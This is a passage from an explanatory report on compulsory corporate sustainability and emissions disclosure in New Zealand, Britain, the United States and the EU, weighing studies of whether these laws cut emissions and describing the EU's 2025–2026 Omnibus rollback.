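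That month Parliament passed a law, by 67 votes to 53, to block lawsuits that seek to hold companies liable for climate harm, as CNA's *New Zealand blocks lawsuits against firms over climate harm* (2026) reported. The law also affects how useful climate reports are, because a possible lawsuit is a financial risk that a heavy emitter might have to disclose to its investors. Without that risk, the damage a company does to others matters less to its own finances.

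### The ISSB standard

IFRS S2, the climate standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued in 2023, keeps the TCFD's four headings but requires companies to disclose more detail, such as industry-specific metrics and, where material, Scope 3 emissions. It uses financial rather than double materiality.

The board is a private body, so its standard binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it, often with changes. Turkey's version has applied since 2024 and Australia's since 2025, both starting with larger companies. New Zealand wrote its own standards, which its officials describe as broadly aligned with the ISSB's. The British government consulted in 2025 on a national version of the ISSB standard to replace the TCFD-based rules.

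Even a shared standard does not make companies fully comparable. Two airlines can both follow IFRS S2 and still test their strategies against different scenarios, so a reader cannot tell which is better prepared. Armour and colleagues had proposed that mandates go beyond the TCFD by requiring standardised scenarios and raw data on individual assets. An investor could then put both airlines through the same test.

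### The Modern Slavery Act statement

Britain has a longer record with a compulsory narrative report on forced labour. Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish an annual statement describing the steps they have taken to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. Official guidance suggests that they cover their policies, supplier checks and staff training. But *Proposed Amendments to the UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, notes that companies decide what to include and that the law provides no financial penalties for failing to comply. A company can satisfy the Act by stating that it has taken no steps, an option that LexBlog lists among the provisions recommended for removal.

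The government-commissioned *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015* (Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss, 2019) cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered by the Act were not complying at all. Large listed companies did better. *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022), a study of 100 of them for the Financial Reporting Council, found that about one in ten had no statement and that only around a third of the published statements were clear and easy to read. These studies measured reporting. It is much harder to find out whether suppliers used less forced labour, because the people responsible hide it.

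On 4 November 2026 the trade minister, Lord Sarwar, told Parliament in a written statement, *Responsible Business Conduct*, that the government now plans a duty of due diligence (Sarwar, 2026). A government review had found the existing framework "fragmented and overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". The duty will require businesses to identify, assess and address the risks of human rights abuses and labour exploitation in their operations and supply chains. It will apply to British businesses with a worldwide turnover above £350 million and to foreign businesses that earn more than that in Britain.

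Suppose a supermarket chain learns that a supplier of its tinned tomatoes may be holding workers' passports. Under the 2015 Act, it could publish a statement describing its supplier policy and do nothing more. Under the planned law, it would have to act on the risk. If it failed to act and a regulator found that forced labour had produced the tomatoes, the regulator could order them withdrawn from sale in Great Britain. Both conditions have to hold, so a company that had carried out proper checks could apparently avoid such an order even if forced labour went undetected.

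The annual statement will continue alongside the new duty. Legal 500's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) describes a separate bill that would prescribe the statement's contents and require a director to verify it, while keeping the £36 million threshold. Smaller companies above that threshold would face a stricter reporting duty, and only the largest would also have to carry out due diligence. The government hopes to bring in the due-diligence regime in December 2027, but it had not published a bill when it announced this.

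The review supports the view that this statement was not enough, but the announcement does not amount to an official verdict that disclosure failed. The mandate was unusually weak, with no required content and no fines, so its record cannot show how a stricter version would have performed. The government also had other motives, since Sarwar said that Britain had fallen out of step with its G7 partners and other major trading economies. Outsiders will struggle to judge how much the evidence influenced the decision, because the government does not intend to publish the review's full outcomes, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government To Introduce Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Regime* (2026).

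## Compulsory emissions figures from British companies and American plants

Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions about seven years before it asked them for climate reports on the TCFD model. The United States published its first emissions figures for individual industrial plants in 2012. Economists can use such figures to check whether emissions fell once publication began, which they can't do with descriptions of a board's procedures. The main studies of the two laws estimate that emissions fell by 7% to 17% relative to companies or plants that the laws did not cover.

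### Britain's 2013 duty

The British duty to report emissions took effect on 1 October 2013, through regulations under the Companies Act. It applies to companies incorporated in Britain with shares on the main London market or certain foreign exchanges. Each must state its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in its annual report, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Companies must also give their methods, the previous year's figures, and at least one ratio, such as emissions per pound of sales. Directors who are reckless about complying face fines.

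Much of this information was already public. Since 2005 the European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS), a market in emissions permits, has covered large sites such as steelworks, refineries and power stations, whose verified emissions appear in an open register. Anyone could look up a British company's plants there, but they had to work out which plants it owned and add up their emissions.

In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) traced each plant to the listed company that ultimately owned it and totalled each company's Scope 1 emissions from its plants for 2009 to 2018. Their final sample had 24 British companies and 104 from other EU countries, most of them manufacturers. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others.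 Their gross margins, the share of sales left after production costs, did not change significantly.

The register is an unusual strength of this study because the ETS measured and verified emissions the same way before and after 2013. The British companies therefore could not have produced the fall by changing how they calculated the figures in their annual reports.

British emissions dropped as soon as the duty applied and stayed lower for about two years, but then the two groups converged again. British companies' emissions may have risen, or the other companies' may have fallen. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a few large plants can move the average when there are only 24 British companies. A 2020 working paper by Downar and colleagues put the cut at 14% to 18%. The published estimate leaves out plants that closed, even temporarily, and would rise to about 26% if they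 were included. Leaving them out is safer, because a company may close a steelworks for reasons unrelated to disclosure, such as being unable to sell the steel.

The register also does not cover everything companies might have done. A factory that shuts down its own generator and buys electricity instead lowers its Scope 1 emissions but raises its Scope 2 emissions, which the study did not measure. The researchers could not observe plants outside Europe either.

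Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated that the same law led to a larger cut, of about 16%. An earlier version of their paper reports that, before adjustment, the average British company's emissions fell by 14.2% between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016, compared with 3.7% for the average company elsewhere in Europe. Adjusting for industry and other differences raised the estimated effect of the law to about 15%, or 17% for emissions relative to the company's physical assets.

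According to Downar and colleagues, these figures came from commercial estimates and from voluntary reports to the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), a non-profit that surveys companies about their emissions. A company that measured more carefully after 2013 might therefore appear to have cut its emissions, so the smaller estimate from the register is more reliable.

Jouvenot and Krueger add evidence on why companies responded. After the law, institutional investors reduced their holdings in high-emitting British companies relative to low-emitting ones, and the press reported more controversies about pollution and climate change at high emitters. When the first reports came out, share prices rose at companies with low emissions for their industry and fell at those with high emissions. Jouvenot and Krueger found none of these effects among other European companies. Share prices should hardly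 have moved if investors had already collected the figures from the ETS register, so putting the total in the annual report seems to have mattered.

Downar and colleagues report that Grewal (2021) found a similar result even among companies that already disclosed their emissions voluntarily to the CDP. The British companies in that group cut their emissions more than the others did after 2013.

### America's plant-by-plant figures

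The American law requires reports from individual plants rather than whole companies. Congress funded the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2008, mainly to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data for future rules. A national price on emissions had considerable support at the time. Plants must report if they emit more than a threshold, usually 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. In 2010 the programme covered more than 6,200 plants, which produced roughly half of the country's emissions.

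Many plants must report each boiler or furnace separately, using methods the EPA prescribes. The operator of a small boiler can estimate its emissions by multiplying the mass of fuel it burns by a standard factor, while the largest units need equipment that measures emissions continuously. No outside party has to verify the reports, but the EPA's software checks them for errors. The law allows fines of up to $37,500 a day for failing to report or falsifying a report.

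Manufacturers objected to this level of detail. The EPA received 766 letters about its proposed rules for reporting emissions from burning fuel, and the vast majority came from manufacturers arguing that a total for each plant would be enough. None came from investors, who are the main audience for most climate disclosure rules.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that American plants cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian plants after the EPA published the first figures in January 2012. Canadian plants, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004, were a useful comparison because the two countries' economies grow and shrink together and pipelines connect their energy markets. Tomar compared plants within the same industry and year, and left out power plants, which already faced detailed reporting rules. His main data end in 2013,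 but the result held when he extended them to 2016.

The programme also helps separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. The promises that chemical manufacturers made before their first toxic-release figures came out could have been a response to either. Here, plants began measuring in 2010 and reported privately to the EPA in 2011, months before the public saw the figures. Nobody had recorded the plants' emissions before 2010, so to see whether they had reacted early, Tomar estimated those emissions from their carbon monoxide. Plants already had to report this toxic gas, which burning fuel produces along with carbon dioxide.

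He found no significant cut in 2010 or 2011, but a clear one in 2012. The estimates are rough enough to allow for an early cut of up to about 3%. Still, the plants had known since 2009 that their figures would be published, so neither measurement nor the prospect of publicity seems to have had much effect before publication.

### Learning from rivals' figures

Tomar argues that plants cut emissions because managers could now compare their own plants with their rivals'. Suppose the manager of a cement works knows from the local market that her plant and a competitor's each make about a million tonnes of cement a year. She learns from the EPA's figures that her plant emits 850,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the competitor's emits 700,000. This tells her that a plant like hers can emit about 0.15 tonnes less carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, and she may be able to work out how from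 the figures for individual kilns.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the delay in publication. At the start of 2012, managers could see their rivals' figures for 2010 but not for 2011. Tomar ranked plants by how much carbon dioxide they emitted for their output, compared with others in the same industry and state. Plants that ranked badly on the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. Once he took the 2010 ranking into account, the 2011 ranking did not help predict the cuts. If dirty plants had been catching up for some other reason, such as replacing old equipment, the more recent ranking should have predicted the cuts better.

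Other tests are consistent with this explanation but weaker. The spread of emissions within American industries shrank by 20% to 31%, depending on the measure, relative to Canadian industries. Plants cut emissions more if their owners regularly looked up other companies' financial filings, although that result is statistically significant only in a larger dataset that identifies just 60% of the companies correctly. The processes that plants used to burn fuel became more like those of their low-emitting rivals, but Tomar had no Canadian data on processes for comparison.

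Fear of future laws seems to have been one reason for managers to clean up plants that they learned were dirtier than rivals'. The cut in emissions was about 5% larger at plants in states whose senators had supported more climate legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public, and the share prices of high and low emitters did not clearly diverge when the figures came out.

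This differs from the British results, perhaps because British companies report their total emissions to shareholders, while the American programme lists figures for individual plants on a government website. If so, where a law requires emissions to be published may affect who acts on them. In Britain, Jouvenot and Krueger did find, like Tomar, that emissions within industries became more alike.

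### Emissions that moved between power plants

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied the power plants that Tomar left out. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, they found that plants covered by the American programme reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7%. The effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies, which the economists interpret as a sign of pressure from the public or shareholders.

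They also found that companies had gamed the programme by shifting emissions from their reporting plants to their exempt ones, which lowered the figures the companies had to publish. Emissions at some small exempt plants rose by at least 25%, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

That rise probably offset only part of the 7% fall, because exempt plants are small. Suppose a company owns a reporting plant that emits 500,000 tonnes a year and an exempt one that emits 20,000. Moving 5,000 tonnes' worth of generation to the exempt plant would raise that plant's emissions by 25% but lower the reporting plant's by only 1%. A real cut of 7% at the reporting plant would save 35,000 tonnes, and the company would need seven such exempt plants to cancel it out.

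Shifting emissions between plants causes a bigger problem for the estimate. Muller explains in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024), an article for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the study relies on differences in what plants had to disclose. Emissions that only move between plants therefore count as a cut, as they do when a listed company sells a plant to a private one. In the example, the reporting plant would seem to have improved by 26 percentage points relative to the exempt one.

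### Carbon prices, cheap gas and lower output

Emissions might have fallen in these years for reasons other than disclosure. The most obvious in Britain is the carbon price floor, an extra charge on electricity producers that began in 2013, the same year as the reporting duty. Downar and colleagues excluded the energy sector from their main sample for this reason, and found much the same result with it included. The ETS also entered a new phase in 2013 and gave away fewer permits, but this mostly affected power generators, while manufacturers in Britain and the rest of the EU kept most of their free permits.

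The effect of the price floor is harder to exclude from results that count Scope 2 emissions. Suppose a British supermarket chain uses the same amount of electricity every year, and power producers respond to the price floor by burning less coal. If each unit of electricity then causes 20% less carbon dioxide, the chain's Scope 2 emissions fall by 20% even though it has done nothing to reduce them. This could explain part of the larger estimate from Jouvenot and Krueger, who measured companies' total emissions.

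In the United States, the main rival explanation is cheap gas. New drilling methods had increased American gas production since 2005, and burning gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning oil or coal. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices, and his Canadian plants drew on the same connected market. Cheap gas is a bigger problem for the power-plant study, because power companies choose between coal and gas as their main fuel. Comparing large plants with small ones removes the effect of cheap gas only if both could switch fuels equally easily. Carbon prices are less of a concern because the United States had no national carbon price. Tomar excluded California and found that the few states with a carbon price did not explain his result.

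Companies can also emit less by producing less. The British companies' emissions fell by about 13% relative to their production costs and by about 10% relative to their sales, so lower output does not seem to explain the result. Tomar had no production figures for his plants, so he used other pollutants to stand in for output. A paper mill, for example, releases certain chemical vapours in amounts that depend on how much pulp it makes rather than on the fuel it burns. Relative to these pollutants, the plants' emissions fell by about 7%, although this result was no longer statistically significant once he included all his adjustments.

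He also checked whether companies had moved production abroad. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement and concrete, which are expensive to move, and American companies increased their capital spending relative to Canadian ones. Both findings suggest that the American companies changed their plants rather than relocating them.

The British estimate could also reflect something else that affected only British companies after 2013. For instance, the same regulations required listed companies to describe their environmental policies and how effective these were. Downar and colleagues acknowledge that this broader duty might have contributed to the cuts, so the 8% reduction cannot be attributed to emissions reporting alone.

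The research review *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* expresses "cautious optimism" in its subtitle, which seems fair. Two studies with different data, countries and comparison groups estimated that compulsory disclosure cut emissions at industrial plants by close to 8%. This is much better evidence of real effects than any available for narrative climate reports. But the British cut faded, and nobody has shown that the American one would have lasted without the threat of further laws.

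### What made the figures usable

Much of the value of the American figures came from prescribed methods, because managers can learn from a rival's figure only if both plants count emissions in the same way. The British regulations require only "robust and accepted methods", but companies with plants in the ETS already had to follow its detailed rules and have accredited verifiers check the results. Companies outside the ETS had more freedom to choose their methods, and the register contains no evidence of what they did.

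Companies also convert every gas into a common unit, carbon dioxide equivalent, so a reader can compare a plant that leaks methane with one that burns coal. The reader can then divide emissions by output to compare a large plant with a small one.

Plant-level figures are the most useful kind for a rival's engineers, who want to know about a particular furnace. Investors have to add them up by company, which is hard because plants' records name their owners inconsistently from year to year. Tomar spent 50 to 100 hours working out who owned the plants in his study. The British law requires a single total for each company, which saves investors that work but doesn't show which plants produced the emissions. Companies with many plants, several industries or a large share of their emissions abroad made smaller cuts, perhaps because their managers could learn less from a single total about where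 to act.

Emissions figures can have an effect even if few people read them. The EPA's database of greenhouse gas reports received just over 100,000 page views between January 2013 and June 2020, about 37 a day. That is too few to reach many consumers, but the readers could include the engineers at most of the plants in an industry.

Finally, researchers could check the figures against data that companies had reported for another purpose. The ETS register showed emissions from before the British duty began, and American carbon monoxide records provided a less precise baseline. To mislead the researchers, a company would have had to falsify two sets of records consistently and risk penalties under separate rules. Without earlier records like these, a study of a new disclosure law has no reliable baseline, because companies only start publishing when the law takes effect.

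### The American programme under threat

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most reporting under the programme, which now covers about 8,200 plants. It received more than 50,000 comments. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the EPA moved the deadline for the 2025 figures from 30 October 2026 to 10 March 2027 to give itself more time to consider the comments. The agency called the extension part of the government's campaign to reduce regulation, because it eases the burden on companies.

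The agency has not yet ended the reporting duty, so plants must still report their 2025 figures. But even a delay makes the programme less useful to managers who want to compare their plants with rivals', because the data will be older. Ending the duty would also remove the main record economists would need to find out whether emissions rose again once companies no longer had to publish them.

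## The European Union's sustainability reporting rules

The American programme had published emissions figures for more than ten years before the EPA proposed to end most of it. The European Union (EU) moved to scale back its most detailed reporting law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022, much sooner, while many companies were still preparing their first reports. The CSRD had replaced a far looser law from 2014, so the EU has tried both loose and detailed rules on many of the same companies.

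### The loose mandate of 2014

The Non-Financial Reporting Directive applied to listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Between 2016 and 2018, member states passed the national laws needed to put the directive into effect. Starting with the 2017 financial year, companies had to report their policies, results and main risks relating to the environment, social and employee matters, human rights and corruption.

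As Ernst explains in *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD*, the directive prescribed no reporting standard and no indicators. A company could follow any national or international framework, and if it left a subject out, it only had to explain why. Suppose one chemical company publishes the tonnes of waste from each of its plants, and another writes a page about its commitment to recycling. Both have complied, but a reader cannot compare the two companies. Each government also decided how strictly to enforce its own version of the directive.

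The drafters wanted this freedom because a bank and a steelmaker have different problems, and they hoped that companies would report what was relevant to their own business. Ernst places the directive in a school of legal thought called New Governance, in which the state makes companies account for themselves but lets them, their investors and campaigners decide what counts as good conduct.

### What companies did after 2014

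The best-known study of the directive's effects on company behavior, Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), compared listed European companies covered by the directive with similar American companies that were not. The European companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the first reports were due. The increase was concentrated among companies that had previously done and reported little.

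The early increase came before any reports were published, which suggests that managers were preparing for scrutiny. American industrial plants, by contrast, did not clearly cut emissions until their figures became public. The two results are compatible if the European companies started with steps such as adopting a policy or training staff, which take less time and money than rebuilding a furnace. But the 2015 Paris climate agreement also came between the directive's adoption and the first reports, and it may have put more pressure on European companies than on American ones.

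The directive's effects are also hard to measure. Ernst notes that earlier studies mostly examined reporting practices or ratings from outside agencies. These agencies rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that starts reporting an old recycling scheme can look as if it has just begun to recycle. Göttingen University's notice about the study, titled *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, says that further tests found meaningful increases in activity beyond any attempt to greenwash. *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility* (Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues, 2022) also found that both transparency and performance rose, in a large sample of European non-financial companies between 2008 and 2018.

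Ernst looked at emissions, waste and water use instead. The study compares European companies with American ones that operated only in the United States, from 2010 to 2021. It estimates that the directive cut the European companies' total greenhouse gas emissions by about 22%, or 14% with a simpler method. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because it matches the study's coefficient for Scope 1 emissions alone. The coefficient for total emissions gives about 17%:

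1 − e^(−0.1814) ≈ 0.17.

Either way, the estimate is at least twice the 8% that Downar and colleagues found for Britain's duty to publish a measured total. So large an effect is surprising for a law that did not require companies to publish any particular figure, and several features of the study suggest that part of the fall had other causes. The price of EU emissions permits rose steeply from 2018, while the United States had no national carbon price. Ernst adjusted for the price of imported crude oil to allow for differences between countries, but this does not capture a carbon price. Some of the emissions data are estimates by the company that sells them, although Ernst adjusted for this.

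American companies with at least one subsidiary in the EU also cut their emissions, by about 19% relative to purely domestic ones. Ernst interprets this as an effect of European law outside Europe. But the reduction was almost as large as the one in Europe, even though the directive applied to only part of these companies' business. They were also much larger than the domestic companies, so the reduction could instead come from something large multinationals had in common, such as pressure from global investors.

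Ernst also tested Japanese and Swiss companies, which the directive did not cover, and found that their environmental figures also improved after 2016. Ernst concludes that the test rules out an international trend as the explanation for the European result, because these companies had already been on a different path before 2016. A safer conclusion is that the test is uninformative.

Even if the overall estimate is right, most of the effect came from companies with relatively little to cut. Health care and financial companies reduced their total emissions significantly, but energy, materials and utility companies did not. The average health care company in the data emitted about 0.77 million tonnes a year, and the average energy company 13.6 million. A 25% cut at the health care company, which is roughly Ernst's estimate, therefore saves about as much as a 1.4% cut at the energy company.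 The study's results by sector do include a fall of about half in energy companies' Scope 1 emissions, which is not mentioned in its discussion. A fall that large needs checking against verified records before anyone relies on it.

Ernst suggests that heavy polluters may need rules written for their own industries, including emissions targets, because real cuts there require expensive new equipment.

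### The CSRD and its standards

The CSRD made reporting standards compulsory and no longer let companies explain why they hadn't reported instead of reporting. The Commission expected it to cover about 50,000 companies, up from fewer than 12,000 under the 2014 directive. The first group, mostly companies that already reported under that directive, had to report on the 2024 financial year. Other large companies were to follow a year later, and then smaller listed ones.

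The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the Commission adopted in 2023, cover subjects from climate and water to the workforce and bribery. They divide each subject into datapoints, the items that a company reports, such as its Scope 1 emissions or the share of its staff covered by a collective agreement. The full set had more than 1,000 datapoints, some optional.

No company had to report them all, because each first had to decide which subjects were material. Under double materiality, a dairy company would have to consider both the methane from its suppliers' cows, which warms the climate, and the droughts that could raise the price of feed. It would probably find both material and report on them, but might decide that marine pollution was not. Even a very detailed law therefore gives the company's own judgment a large role.

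An outside assurer also had to check the report, including how the company had made those decisions. The law required limited assurance at first and provided for a later move to reasonable assurance. Some companies reported more than they needed to because they expected to be checked. In its instructions for revising the standards, the Commission warns that assurers may inadvertently encourage companies to report unnecessary information or spend too much on deciding what is material. An assurer runs little risk by asking for another datapoint, and the company pays to produce it.

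### The first reports

Companies published the first CSRD reports in 2025. The Jamaica Stock Exchange's *Early CSRD Filings Reveal How Mandatory EU Disclosure Is Reshaping Corporate Sustainability* describes an analysis of more than 1,100 early filings. Reports had grown by roughly 30% and had become far more standardised, which helps investors compare companies but gives companies less freedom in how they present themselves. Most companies bought assurance from the four largest accounting firms.

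Most reports followed a common structure, and many gave the previous year's figures. The language had become more negative, probably because the standards made companies discuss the harm they do and the risks they face. By contrast, Boiral had found that voluntary sustainability reports left out most significant bad news. Many companies also corrected emissions figures from earlier years, which can mean that the old figures were prepared carelessly but also suggests that somebody was now checking them.

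The reports had familiar weaknesses. Few companies disclosed how much climate change might cost them, information that had also been scarce in TCFD reports. Most companies reported on their suppliers and customers, but often used little data collected directly from them. Few obtained reasonable assurance for their reports.

Kosi and Relard (2023) found that companies already covered by the 2014 directive began to improve the quality of their reporting before any CSRD report was due, while companies facing a reporting duty for the first time did not. This fits the idea that companies get better at reporting with practice, though the experienced companies also faced the earliest deadline.

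All of this concerns reporting. Two years of reports from a changing group of companies are too few to show whether conduct changed, and the EU was already rewriting the law when the first reports came out.

### What the Omnibus removed

In February 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. According to A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*, a "stop-the-clock" directive first postponed some of the requirements in 2025, giving two more years to companies that had been due to start reporting for the 2025 financial year. The main amendments entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write them into national law.

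The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* summarises the final thresholds. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives the old test for large companies.

| | CSRD before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Large companies meeting two of three tests (250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet), plus listed ones | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
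| Groups from outside the EU | More than €150 million turnover in the EU | More than €450 million turnover in the EU, with a subsidiary or branch there above €200 million |
| Standards for individual industries | Planned | Dropped |
| Assurance | Limited, with a later move to reasonable | Limited only |

A company now has to report only if it exceeds both size thresholds. A furniture maker with 300 employees and €60 million in sales no longer has to report, as the Commission intended. But a commodity trader that sells €5 billion of coal a year with 600 employees no longer has to either, because it employs too few people, even though headcount is a poor measure of the harm a company does.

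Companies that reported on 2024 but fall below the new thresholds may skip reporting on 2025 and 2026. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* adds that companies gained wider rights to withhold information. The EU also dropped its planned industry standards, contrary to the advice in Ernst's study, which found the least effect in the industries where such standards would have mattered most.

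The EU also reduced what companies must report. EFRAG, an association that advises the Commission on reporting standards, proposed cutting the mandatory datapoints by 61%. The Commission made limited changes and adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026 in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). XBRL International's *Europe adopts slimmed-down ESRS and voluntary standard* (2026) reports final cuts of more than 60% of mandatory datapoints and more than 70% of all datapoints. Under the regulation, companies must use the new standards from the 2027 financial year and may use them for 2026. Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council had two months, extendable by another two, to scrutinise the text before it could enter into force.

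Some of the revisions should make the reports better. The Commission prioritized figures over narrative text, and the studies of emissions reporting suggest that figures are more useful. A company that publishes a climate plan must now say so if its targets are not compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Under the regulation, companies also "shall not" report immaterial information, with some exceptions. This may shorten reports that companies had padded to satisfy their assurers.

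Other revisions give companies more discretion over what they disclose. Companies may omit information that could seriously harm their commercial position, including estimates of what climate change will cost them, which few disclosed even before the revisions. They also get an extra year before they must provide these estimates.

When reporting emissions, a company can now count either the operations it controls financially or those it runs day to day. If an oil company runs a field that emits 1 million tonnes a year but a partner controls it financially, the company would count those emissions only under the second method. The Commission made this change to match global standards, which may help investors compare a European company with an Australian one. But two European companies are harder to compare if they choose different methods.

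### The argument over the cuts

Supporters of the cuts argued that the reports cost too much at a time when European companies were losing ground to American and Chinese rivals. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had singled out sustainability reporting as a major burden. EFRAG estimated that its revised standards would save companies still covered under the Commission's original proposal €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, an average of 34% of their reporting costs. Those figures imply that these companies would have spent about €11 billion under the old standards over the five years. Including savings by their suppliers and other business partners brings the total savings to about €4.7 billion.

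EFRAG's estimates apply to its own draft rather than to the final text. They also leave out the benefits to readers, which EFRAG found difficult to quantify and described mainly in words. It concluded that the cuts would not significantly affect readers. New Zealand's officials also found benefits difficult to quantify.

*ESG reporting*, an article in AMBA's Ambition magazine (2026), describes a survey of companies that had prepared for the CSRD before the Omnibus exempted them. Of these, 78% called their reporting obligations a bureaucratic burden. Companies that felt this burden were more likely than others to say that reporting had affected their planned investments, foreign business and new products. These are the companies' own opinions, and companies in trouble for other reasons may be quicker to blame reporting. But the companies surveyed had experience preparing to report, which makes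 their complaint harder to dismiss.

A second argument was that much of the data had few users. Michelon (2026), in *Do investors value mandatory sustainability reporting standards?*, points out that sustainability reports serve a wider public than financial reports do, so the standards can include aims that shareholders do not share. Under double materiality, figures on microplastics that a fund manager may have no use for are meant for other readers, such as environmental groups and local authorities. As with the EPA's database, a few of the right readers may be enough to make the data useful, but defenders of the CSRD had little time to find them.

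Opponents of the cuts worried most about losing comparable data. A bank that lends to mid-sized manufacturers would have had standard figures for most of them, and now has to ask for them. Companies with fewer than 1,000 employees can refuse to give larger business partners, including the bank, more information than a voluntary standard contains. The same limit affects the reports of the largest companies. If a small supplier provides no figures, a carmaker will use an industry average in its Scope 3 emissions, so its reported emissions will not change when the supplier switches to a cleaner furnace.

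The cuts also favored companies that had delayed preparing. Suppose two competitors, each with 700 employees, were due to report. One hired staff, bought software and surveyed its suppliers, while the other waited to see if the rules would last. The Omnibus exempted both, so the first had spent money preparing for a requirement that no longer applied to it. That company may still benefit if its customers want the data or if measuring showed it where it was wasting energy. Frank Bold's *Research sheds light onto companies' first year sustainability disclosures* similarly argues that treating reporting only as a compliance cost misses its strategic value to European industry. But other companies have now learned that delaying can save money, which will make the next reporting law harder to introduce.

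The Omnibus also weakened a companion law that regulates companies' conduct directly. The EU's due-diligence directive of 2024 requires companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains. It will now apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, and not until July 2029. The amendments also dropped the directive's requirement to adopt a climate transition plan, which Ernst had hoped would make companies act on what they published. Companies were therefore relieved of detailed reporting without having to accept stricter rules on their conduct in return.

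### Fund categories that became labels

Fund managers have been subject to a separate disclosure law, the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), since March 2021. It requires a fund to support its sustainability claims. A fund that promotes environmental or social characteristics must publish the information required by Article 8, and one whose objective is sustainable investment must meet the more demanding disclosure requirements of Article 9.

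The drafters wrote these articles to determine what a fund had to explain, and set no quality standard for either. Article 8 in particular has no minimum for how green a fund must be. It could cover both a fund that mainly buys the largest European companies but excludes tobacco and a fund that picks each company for its low emissions, and buyers can tell the two apart only by reading the documents.

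Few savers do, and the people selling funds wanted something shorter, so they began to call Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green", as if an official body had graded them. Fund managers then had a reason to choose the article that sold best. When regulators made clear that an Article 9 fund should hold almost nothing but sustainable investments, managers moved hundreds of funds down to Article 8 in late 2022 and early 2023. Many of those funds had been sold as dark green, and reclassifying them did not by itself change what they held.

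Los Angeles restaurants also carry a simple grade, but an inspector awards it after checking the kitchen, whereas under the SFDR the fund manager chose the category. Readers tend to turn complicated disclosures into a grade whether or not the law provides one, and a grade that isn't tied to a standard can mislead them more than no grade.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the two articles with three true categories, for sustainable funds, funds that invest in companies making a transition, and funds with a more basic ESG approach. At least 70% of a fund's investments would have to follow its stated strategy, and each category would exclude certain businesses. Managers could then use the categories openly as labels, because a fund would have to meet a standard to qualify. Simpson Thacher reports that the proposal was still pending in November 2026.

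The EU has been less willing to set such standards for advertising. The Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2023, would have required companies to prove voluntary environmental claims, such as a shampoo bottle being "made with 30% less plastic", and have an independent body verify them before using them. In its work programme of 4 November 2026, the Commission confirmed that it intends to withdraw the proposal within six months. A separate consumer law, which took effect in September 2026, still bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance.

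### Why the detailed law was vulnerable

Governments never cut back the 2014 directive before replacing it with the stronger CSRD. The directive's looseness probably helped it survive, since a company that disliked it could comply with a few pages of text. The CSRD gave companies much more to object to. But New Zealand's reporting regime shows that narrative mandates are vulnerable too, and the CSRD was broader than the directive as well as more detailed. It applied to perhaps four times as many companies and covered subjects far beyond climate. *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy*, by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, contrasts this "sweeping" framework with California's narrower focus on climate risks and emissions. Each added subject brought new costs and opponents, so we cannot tell from the record whether an equally detailed law on emissions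 alone would have met the same resistance.

The timetable made matters worse, because most companies covered by the CSRD had not yet reported when the Commission proposed the cuts. They were paying to prepare and could save the remaining expense if the law changed. The investors and campaigners who might have defended the data had barely seen any. Several member states, including Germany, had not written the CSRD into national law by the time the first reports were due. Phasing in a law gives companies time to learn, but it also lets them lobby before anyone depends on the results.

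The CSRD remains in force for the largest companies, which must still report under common standards, with double materiality and outside assurance. These companies produce a large share of total emissions and can most easily afford the reporting. Those that were due to report on the 2025 financial year and remain in scope will now publish their first compulsory reports in 2028, more than five years after the EU passed the law.

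## The climate rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission

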